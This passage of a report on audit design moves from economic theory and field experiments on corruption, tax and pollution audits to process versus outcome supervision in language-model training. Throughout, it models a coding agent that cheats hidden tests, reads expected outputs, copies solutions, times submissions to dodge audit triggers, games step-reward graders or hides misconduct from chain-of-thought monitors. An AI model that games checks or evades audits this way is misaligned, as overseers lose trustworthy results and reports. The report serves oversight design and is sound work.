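Other work refines the rule without reversing it. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* lets the employer choose how thoroughly to investigate, and finds that this effort should generally decrease as the result improves. *Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis* offers a psychological reason for concentrating on poor results: employees feel disappointed when they fall short of a standard.

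Whether the overseer can commit also matters. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, compared an employer who sees a worker's result before deciding whether to check on them with one who decides first. In his main model, honest effort always succeeds, while a shirker sometimes succeeds by luck. Waiting for the result can hurt an employer who cannot commit, because a success makes shirking look less likely and so weakens the reason to check. An employer who can commit loses nothing by waiting, since they can ignore the result.

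Strausz found that such an employer will audit successes only if they already audit every failure. The employer may do better by auditing only failures. In his model a failure proves that the worker shirked, so the threat to audit failures is credible. The worker therefore always makes an effort and never fails, and no audit takes place. But a worker who shirked could still succeed by luck and escape the audit, so the reward for honest work has to be larger.

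Suppose effort costs the worker 2, a shirker succeeds half the time, and a check costs 1. An employer who audits only failures must pay 4 for honest work instead of 2. If success is worth 6 to the employer, auditing only failures yields a profit of 2, compared with 2.5 from deciding whether to audit before the result is known. If success is worth 10, the profits are 6 and 5.5. Waiting for the result is therefore better when shirking would cost the employer enough to justify the higher pay.

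The same limit applies to the coding agent. Only 30% of shortcuts fail the hidden test, so auditing every failure catches at most 27% of shortcuts. That deters the agent when $F=4$ but not when $F=1$. Once honest fixes sometimes fail, the threat of audits also stops working unless some audits are carried out. An uncommitted overseer who was sure the agent was honest would put every failure down to bad luck and skip the audit, so Strausz's result of full compliance without audits no longer holds.

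### Routine checks and investigations after harm

Users sometimes discover a shortcut before the overseer does. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) compares routine monitoring, which cannot depend on how serious an offence is, with investigation, which can. If some offences are not reliably reported, or investigation costs too much, the regulator has to monitor. It should then use monitoring and graduated fines to deter smaller offences, without investigating them. For larger offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary the rate of investigation.

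The earlier example of a small shortcut with a gain of 1 and a large one with a gain of 2 shows what this division of labour can save. With a penalty of 4, deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.2 for the small shortcut and one third for the large one. Outcome checks on two thirds of tasks deter the small shortcut. Suppose half of the large shortcuts would lead a user to report a fault. The overseer can then deter the large shortcut as well by promising a process audit for 37% of such reports.

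The total cost stays near 0.67, because an honest agent produces few reports to investigate. Even if 1% of honest fixes drew a complaint, the investigations would add only 0.07 per task. Without user reports, the overseer would have to test every task and audit about 5% of them, at a cost of 2.06. Reports arrive after the harm, so this policy is a poor choice when the large shortcut could do irreversible damage.

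The checks also differ in how many kinds of violation they can catch. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1989) distinguishes effort directed at one type of act from effort that may catch many types, such as a police patrol. A hidden test for one known trick is specific, while a broad reading of a transcript is general. An overseer who doesn't know which shortcuts the agent might take has more reason to put effort into the general check.

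### Audits after a good result

Investigating only bad results suits workers who slack off, because slacking tends to make results worse, but a coding agent's shortcut often makes the result look better. The figures from the Qwen Team's review of its own model imply that about 5.2% of passing runs had retrieved material from an existing solution, compared with 3.0% of failing ones. An overseer who read only the failures would miss the copying in passing runs, where the rate was higher.

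It makes sense to choose which tasks to investigate by how much more likely each result is after a shortcut than after honest work. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, found a similar rule for employers who pay to turn detailed performance data into a few ratings. For a single worker who chooses between high and low effort, the employer should order the data by how much more likely it is under low effort than under high effort, then divide it at cutoffs. If some shortcuts produce very poor work and others produce implausibly good work, both extremes deserve attention. Young (1986) calls such investigations "2-tailed" in the subtitle of *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*.

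Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that the right trigger for an audit can change with the audit's cost. They consider a customer who pays an AI provider by results and worries that the provider will secretly use a cheaper model. The customer runs a small evaluation first and can then pay for a larger one. One study used data on six OpenAI models from a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, with two tests in the small evaluation and eight in the larger one. The contract had to make the provider use the best model.

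When further tests were cheap, the best contract required them after a perfect first round. When they were more expensive, it required them only after a complete failure, and at still higher prices it didn't require them at all. A likely reason for testing again only after a complete failure is that a good model rarely fails every test, so the customer seldom pays for the second round. These results come from calculations on benchmark data, not from real contracts, and the second round was also an outcome check. A process audit reveals different information, so it might be best to run one after a different first-round result.

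Their question-answering study used an even cruder first signal, answer length. Under the best contract, a human judge inspected the short answers, and the customer paid 47 cents for each one the judge preferred to a reference answer. The customer paid 3 cents for long answers without inspecting them. The customer's net gain was 14% higher than under the closest alternative without a second stage. Here the customer used inspection to confirm that an answer had earned a bonus, which is a reason to inspect promising work even without suspecting fraud.

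For a coding agent, a suspiciously good result might be a difficult bug fixed in a tenth of the usual time. Suppose the agent has a shortcut that the hidden test never catches. It finishes this quickly on 40% of tasks when it uses the shortcut and on 2% when it works honestly. With $F=4$, auditing 56% of the fast results is enough to deter the shortcut, and costs 0.22 per task, compared with 4.44 for random audits. With $F=1$, the overseer must audit every fast result and 26% of the others, which costs 5.5 per task, compared with 11.1 for random audits.

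These savings disappear if the agent learns about the trigger and can wait before submitting its work. With $F=4$, the overseer would then never audit the shortcut. To restore deterrence, the overseer would have to audit a random 22.2% of tasks, the same rate as without the trigger. A trigger is more useful when avoiding it also reduces the gain from cheating. For example, if the overseer audits improbably high scores, the agent can avoid triggering an audit only by accepting a lower score.

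## What audits did in field experiments, 2007 to 2018

So far, this report has relied on assumptions about how audited parties respond. Several experiments tested these assumptions by randomly choosing which people or firms would face an audit. The experiments measured whether people cheat less when audits become more likely, whether they switch to conduct that auditors don't check, and whether auditors report what they find.

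### A certain audit for village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured how much the threat of an audit deterred corruption in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. Olken randomized audits by subdistrict, because officials might otherwise have feared that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would come to theirs too.

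The accounts had to add up to the full grant, so stolen money had to appear as spending on materials or labour. Engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost without theft.

In villages with the usual 4% audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing. Where an audit was certain, 19.2% was missing, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. The estimate is imprecise. In a version of the analysis that compares villages only within similar groups of subdistricts, the reduction is 4.8 points and could be due to chance. The reduction stays close to 9 points in every version when smaller structures such as culverts are included.

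The threat of an audit seems to explain the reduction better than any corrections the auditors made. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did not differ significantly from the others.

Missing spending fell somewhat both in villages with little theft and in villages with a lot. That makes sense if officials differ in what they stand to lose and can choose how much to steal. If there were a single deterrence threshold, officials in every village would either steal as before or stop entirely.

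Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing, partly because the audits did not catch every theft. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing tender documents, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. The main penalties were embarrassment at a public meeting and perhaps a lost election. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. This suggests that heavier penalties make audits more effective, although the experiment did not randomize election dates.

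The auditors rated both the paperwork and the finished road, which also allows a rough comparison of process audits with outcome checks. Missing spending was 5.5 points lower when the paperwork score was one standard deviation better, but it had no detectable relation to the road score. The road score rated construction quality on a three-point scale, which may be too coarse to show how much rock went into a road.

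### Jobs for relatives and invitations for neighbours

The auditors did not examine who worked on the project. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These differences are large, since on average 30% of households had someone working on the road. They measure substitution, a shift toward conduct that the audit doesn't cover.

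Villages may also have hired relatives because they were honestly trying to find reliable workers before an audit. If so, one might expect audited villages to also hire more people with many social ties, but Olken found no significant increase. He considered this evidence for nepotism suggestive, not conclusive.

In a separate randomization, the researchers tested monitoring by the villagers themselves. In some villages, they distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, they also handed out anonymous comment forms and had the results read aloud. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%. The table shows the estimated change in missing spending, in percentage points.

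| | All major road items | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

The columns don't average neatly because Olken worked with logarithms. Only two figures here have reasonable statistical support, the overall effect of audits and the effect of invitations on wages, and both narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level.

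Workers who came to a meeting had a personal reason to ask about unpaid wages, while the benefit of recovering stolen rock would have been shared by the whole village. Materials made up about two thirds of road spending, so recovering wages did little to reduce total missing spending. Comment forms reduced missing spending when schools distributed them but not when neighbourhood heads did. The forms neighbourhood heads distributed came back more favourable even though more money was missing in those villages, apparently because officials had influenced who got to comment.

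Each government audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Olken pointed out that audit costs rise roughly in proportion to the audit rate, while the deterrent effect may level off. Auditing a quarter or half of the projects might therefore have been better value, but the experiment tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

### Learning the risk from past audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

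The first round of audits measured how much people evaded. In the 2010 version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the estimated evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 2%, and nearly nine tenths of the evasion came from the remaining 5%. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the researchers attributed low evasion in advanced economies more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

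A third-party report works like an outcome check that the tax authority can run on every return with little effort. Where such a check exists, auditors find little more. This gives an overseer with a limited budget a reason to concentrate process audits on work that no independent record covers.

In the second year of their experiment, Kleven and colleagues measured deterrence. They found that people the tax authority had audited declared substantially more self-reported income afterwards. Letters stating the probability of an audit also increased self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated probability was higher.

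In the basic inspection model, a random audit shouldn't change anyone's later behaviour, because everybody already knows the audit rate. The researchers concluded that taxpayers had been unsure of the risk and revised their estimate after an audit. An audit can also teach people what they must declare, but that would not explain why the probability stated in a letter mattered.

Brazil's federal government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20%. Using a model of political incentives, they attributed most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the data covered 2,241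 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so only 292 were repeat visits.

The 8% in the Brazilian study is a much smaller effect than Olken's 8 percentage points, which amounted to about 30% of the missing money. The two studies also measured different things. Olken raised the chance of an audit, while the Brazilian study compared places that had been audited before with places that had not. Both groups were still exposed to the audit lottery, so the comparison doesn't capture any deterrent effect of the lottery itself.

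Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the same Brazilian audits and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. This surprised them because the audits do help remove corrupt politicians from office. They studied corruption among bureaucrats, who don't face elections, so the two findings may both be right. But Avis and colleagues credited mainly non-electoral penalties, which should deter bureaucrats too, so the findings still partly conflict.

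### When the auditor works for the audited firm

Ferrali and Kim describe Brazil's auditors as professional and largely free of political pressure. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had much weaker reasons to be honest. Highly polluting plants there had to submit an annual environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

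*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, a random draw assigned the auditor, and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineers back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings by repeating them on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

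Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of all readings fell just below it. The engineers checked and found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform reduced this false reporting by about 80%.

The reform raised $d_P$, the audit's chance of catching a violation. The researchers' estimates imply that auditors reported at most about 35% of readings over the limit under the old system and at most about 86% under the new one. These are upper bounds because some reported violations may not have been real. In the coding agent example with $F=1$, an audit that catches 35% of shortcuts can't reach the threshold of 0.5 even if the overseer audits every task. If the audit catches 86%, auditing 58% of tasks is enough.

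Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the increase did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants under the new system, which suggests that the bonus helped. Because the bonus paid for accuracy rather than for finding violations, it gave auditors no reason to hope for violations.

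The reformed audits also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

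The penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power disconnected in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore posed little risk to a moderately polluting plant, and honest auditing deterred pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the findings.

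### Answering for the process or for the results

Psychologists have studied what happens when people expect to justify how they worked (process accountability) or to answer only for what they achieved (outcome accountability). These experiments mostly measure performance, not cheating, so they are more relevant to how accountability distorts effort than to whether it deters cheating.

Laboratory research has tended to favour process accountability. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews this work but points out gaps, especially its neglect of what people infer from a form of accountability about how much their evaluators trust them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) cite experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates, so that, for example, events rated 70% likely happened closer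 to 70% of the time. Most laboratory studies last a single session and use tasks for which the experimenters already know a good method. The balance between process and outcome accountability may be different when conditions change. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors people can then make, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

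A geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested accountability over ten months in 2014 and 2015. The 1,850 participants could each forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The three groups compared below received the same training in good forecasting practice.

The organizers scored the outcome group on accuracy alone. They scored the process group half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on trained raters' judgments of the written justifications. They scored a hybrid group on both accuracy and process, weighted equally.

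The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The table shows the error of each group's averaged forecasts, and how often people revised their own forecasts after reading a member's justification.

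| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew during the season. Typical individuals in the two groups differed much less than the groups' averages did. People held accountable for neither did worse still, with a score of 0.41, but that comparison is weaker because they had no training and joined by a different route.

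The process group's justifications were more persuasive. When readers revised their forecasts, they moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the justification. Process accountability therefore has an advantage when other people need to learn from the work.

In every group, people who said they used the recommended practices forecast more accurately. Yet rewarding good practice produced worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy. Careful people may follow the guidelines more and also forecast better for other reasons, so paying others to follow the guidelines would help less. Forecasters may also have spent time on justifications instead of the forecasts, which would be consistent with the multitask model. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and different guidelines might have worked better.

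The task probably explains much of the conflict with the laboratory work. The forecasters received a clear result for every question and had months to learn from the results. An overseer with equally reliable results has less reason to reward process. Test results are a much poorer guide when a coding agent can pass the tests by cheating.

### From people to trained models

A village head or plant manager who hears about an audit anticipates the consequences and acts accordingly. A language model might read about audits in its instructions, or it might encounter them only through the rewards it receives in training. In the second case, an announcement alone would do nothing, because an audit affects the model through the penalty applied after it catches a violation. The Danish letters are therefore poor evidence about how a model would respond to a stated audit rate.

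The penalties also differ. Officials could lose an election, and plants could have their electricity cut off. A model that has finished training faces no comparable penalty when an audit exposes a shortcut, unless its developer uses the finding to retrain it.

The field results also average over hundreds of separate decision-makers, which helps explain why deterrence looked gradual. Because copies of one model may respond alike, a small change in the audit rate could make violations disappear or return abruptly. Substitution might also be worse in models, because a model in training may try the same kind of task thousands of times and find what the audit doesn't check, whereas Olken's villages had only one project in which to adapt.

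Back-checks should carry over more easily, because they measure the auditor's accuracy whatever the reason for its errors. A language model that reads transcripts has no client to please, but it can still miss shortcuts. In the running example with $F=4$, having an independent auditor repeat one in five process audits would raise the cost from 4.4 to about 5.3 per task, if a repeat costs as much as the original. The overseer could then check the 90% catch rate that the calculation depends on, provided the second auditor doesn't miss the same shortcuts as the first.

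## Grading steps or grading answers in training, from 2022

A developer who trains a model with rewards can base them on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or on each step of the working (process supervision). Researchers have compared the two mainly on mathematics, where answer keys are plentiful and a person can judge a line of working. They have mostly asked which method produces more right answers, but an overseer also wants to know how often a right answer rests on bad reasoning.

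### How the rewards work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simplest scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains how such rewards were used in training. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the training algorithm compared each solution with the rest of its group. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores $(1-0.25)/0.43$, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

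When only the final answer is graded, every step in a solution receives the same score. Training therefore reinforces mistaken steps in solutions that reach the right answer and discourages sound steps in those that don't. These scoring errors tend to average out over many attempts if mistaken steps usually lead to wrong answers.

Process supervision locates the mistake directly, but it needs far more labels. One answer key entry can grade any number of attempts at a problem, but each attempt has new steps to judge. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Outcome supervision needs a label only for the final verdict, while process supervision needs one for each of the 12 steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also considers a compromise, labelling steps only at fixed intervals.

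People cannot label every step a model writes in training. DeepSeek's training run that graded only answers produced about 5.3 million solutions. If each had ten steps, grading the steps would have required about 53 million labels. Developers who want step rewards therefore have people label a sample, then train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade the rest.

### Early results on mathematics

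*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison on a language task, grade-school math word problems. The outcome version of the model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, while the process version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen either by a vote on the final answer or by a reward model. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions with right answers.

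| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

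The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, although outcome training needed only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human-written material per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. The models differed in their reasoning. One solution from an outcome-trained model correctly concluded that a man who changes his mask six times a day needs 12 masks for two days, but its reasoning included the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

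The reasoning figures are rough because raters examined 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The 11.4% would range from 4.8% to 18.0% under the same rules, so the ranges for the top two rows overlap.

A reward model trained only on final answers was fairly good at assessing individual steps. It agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model could recognize a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer. When they trained the solver on this model's scores instead of on whether its final answers were correct, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

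*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this effect into a training method. The method rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right, and the judge gets better at checking steps as a by-product. The explanation for why this works relies on the assumption that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. This assumption is nearly true of arithmetic but fails when a coding agent passes a test with memorized outputs. Uesato and colleagues warned about the same limit, noting that in other fields undesirable behaviour, such as manipulating users, may improve the measured result.

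About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, obtained a clearer win for step labels on harder problems. They worked at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that every step of a new solution was correct, and the researchers submitted the solution with the highest estimate. This method solved 78.2% of a set of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave these results:

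| How the solution was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on answers | 63.8% |
| Vote on the final answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller models on the same solutions, which the large step-trained model labelled in place of humans. Step labels produced better models at every amount of data, but the gap was small when data was scarce. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues, with under 10,000 step labels, saw little difference in final-answer accuracy.

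Lightman and colleagues also looked for the best use of their labellers' time. They mostly gave labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. In the smaller experiments, each of these labels was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. This is an outcome-triggered audit that also requires the work to look convincing. An overseer worried about cheating would instead want to check solutions with right answers and doubtful steps.

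Their experiments measured success by final answers, so they did not show how often a chosen solution had faulty reasoning. They also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and did not test what happens when the solver is trained to score well on it.

### What happened when solvers trained on the grades

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a large gain from training that rewarded only correct answers and the right format for the reasoning and answer. DeepSeek's model R1-Zero had seen no worked solutions after its initial training on general text. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

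DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Third, a solver that trains against a model's grades learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek cautioned that its failure didn't prove the method unworkable. It still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. A grader's mistakes are much less likely to be exploited when it ranks a fixed set of answers than when a solver trains against its grades.

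Other experiments show the effects of that pressure. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's step rewards kept rising during training while its success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes forms such a decline can take. A model rewarded with the sum of its step scores wrote more and more preliminary thinking and less of the solution. Other models put everything into one enormous step, or replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday".

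Adding up step scores encourages this. A correct solution with four steps worth 1 each earns 4, while a vague one with ten steps worth 0.5 each earns 5. If each solution were scored by its worst step, the correct one would earn 1 and the vague one 0.5. *Stop Summation* recommends scoring this way and also checking the final answer.

Answer-only training also seems to work for long chains of reasoning, at least in artificial problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for picking the one conclusion that followed from a list of facts. Each wrong option had a proof that was complete except for one missing or altered fact, so the right answer was hard to guess without following the argument. Doubling the number of steps in the proof roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest logic and multiplied it by six in the richest. This is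 a steep rise, but much slower than the exponential growth that would make answer-only training unworkable.

### How much step labels can add

A theorem from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, helps explain why answers can be enough. They assume that the outcome is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. If so, a learner who sees only totals can often work out the step rewards. Suppose each step is worth either 0 or 1, whatever the other steps are:

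| Steps in the solution | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 1 |
| D and C | 0 |

The first total shows that A and B are worth 1 each. The second then shows that C is worth 0, and the third shows that D is also worth 0. The learner can now predict that D followed by B would earn 1, although nobody has tried that combination.

The data must cover every step that a good strategy would take, in the situations where it would take them, but not every complete sequence of steps. This is a much weaker requirement, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. For a solution of $H$ steps and $n$ recorded attempts, the error in estimating how well a strategy performs is at most of order

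$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how badly the recorded attempts cover the strategy's steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward rules under consideration, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With the other quantities fixed, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many attempts to guarantee the same accuracy.

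That guarantee applies to attempts already on record. A learner that has to find good strategies by trial and error can need far more attempts if it is rewarded only for outcomes. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number grows only with $d^2$. But they also found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a single varied set of experience would cover every strategy well.

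For an overseer, the assumption about sums matters more than the rates. If the overseer objects to a coding agent copying a working fix, that objection isn't part of the total, so no amount of outcome data will reveal it. The theorem implies that step labels may be unnecessary for learning to get good results, but it doesn't cover violations that leave the result unchanged or improve it.

### Step rewards that come from outcomes

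Developers can also reward each step without asking anyone whether it was right. They estimate the chance of eventual success before and after the step, and reward the change. If the chance goes from 0.3 to 0.6, drops to 0.4 and ends at 1 with a correct answer, the steps earn 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. The total is 0.7. Any other route from 0.3 to a correct answer would earn the same total, so adding unnecessary steps doesn't increase the reward.

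Jia and colleagues proved that rewards of this type, which compare each action with what a given strategy would achieve on average, lead to the best outcome. Rewarding the chance of success at every step, instead of the change in that chance, can lead to a worse one. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more generally that training on step rewards is safe for the outcome only if every action that maximizes the total step reward from that point on also gives the best expected result.

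*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate process reward model but corrects its grades using the final answer. The correction removes the grader's tendency to give high grades to wrong solutions that read well, and gives less weight to erratic grades. This improved first-attempt accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a few step labels with many answer labels. It estimates the chance that each step breaks a correct argument or repairs a broken one, so a wrong final answer also provides information about earlier steps.

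These methods make training more efficient, but step rewards that come from outcomes inherit the blind spots of the outcome check. When a coding agent opens the test file and reads the expected outputs, its chance of passing jumps, and so does the reward for that step. The problem is common because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, whether an agent's individual action is correct is often unclear, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. A reward can therefore arrive at every step without anyone having audited the process. (Penalizing a chain of thought for signs of misconduct does audit it, but may teach the model to hide them.)

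### Grading whole proofs

Late in 2025, DeepSeek went back to checking the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued that a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that proof problems often have no final number to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning.

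Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first batch of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. It could therefore earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. After they added this model's judgments to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate. Those quality figures came from the checking model, which the verifier was trained to satisfy, so they may overstate the reports' quality.

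The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

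The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and read each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 readings before the first revision. It accepted a proof early only if all 64 readings found no errors.

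Repeated reading helps if the readings don't all miss the same flaws. A reader with a 30% chance of noticing a flaw would have a 94% chance of noticing it at least once in eight independent readings. But the same model wrote and read the proofs, so its readings probably miss many of the same flaws. Unanimous approval also works only if false positives are very rare. If each reading independently flagged 2% of sound proofs by mistake, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time.

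Checking proofs now takes less compute. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models were within about 10% of the best ones in accuracy, though they contradicted themselves more often. With a set of prompts aimed at the smaller models' typical mistakes, a 35-billion-parameter open model matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model first on DeepSeekMath-V2's output and then with grades for whole proofs. The paper calls its method outcome-reward training, although the grader reads all the reasoning in the proof, since checking a product that is itself an argument means checking the submitted reasoning.

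### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking each step of a proof takes almost no effort when the proof is in a formal language. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already established. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which reduces what remains to be proved. When a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are.

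Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports as step rewards, without human labels or a process reward model. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets full credit. If it fails, the valid tactics before the first error get partial credit, and everything from the error onward counts as a failure because it builds on a broken argument. Training adds these step rewards to a reward for the complete proof.

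The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on two benchmarks, before and after this training.

| Starting model | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
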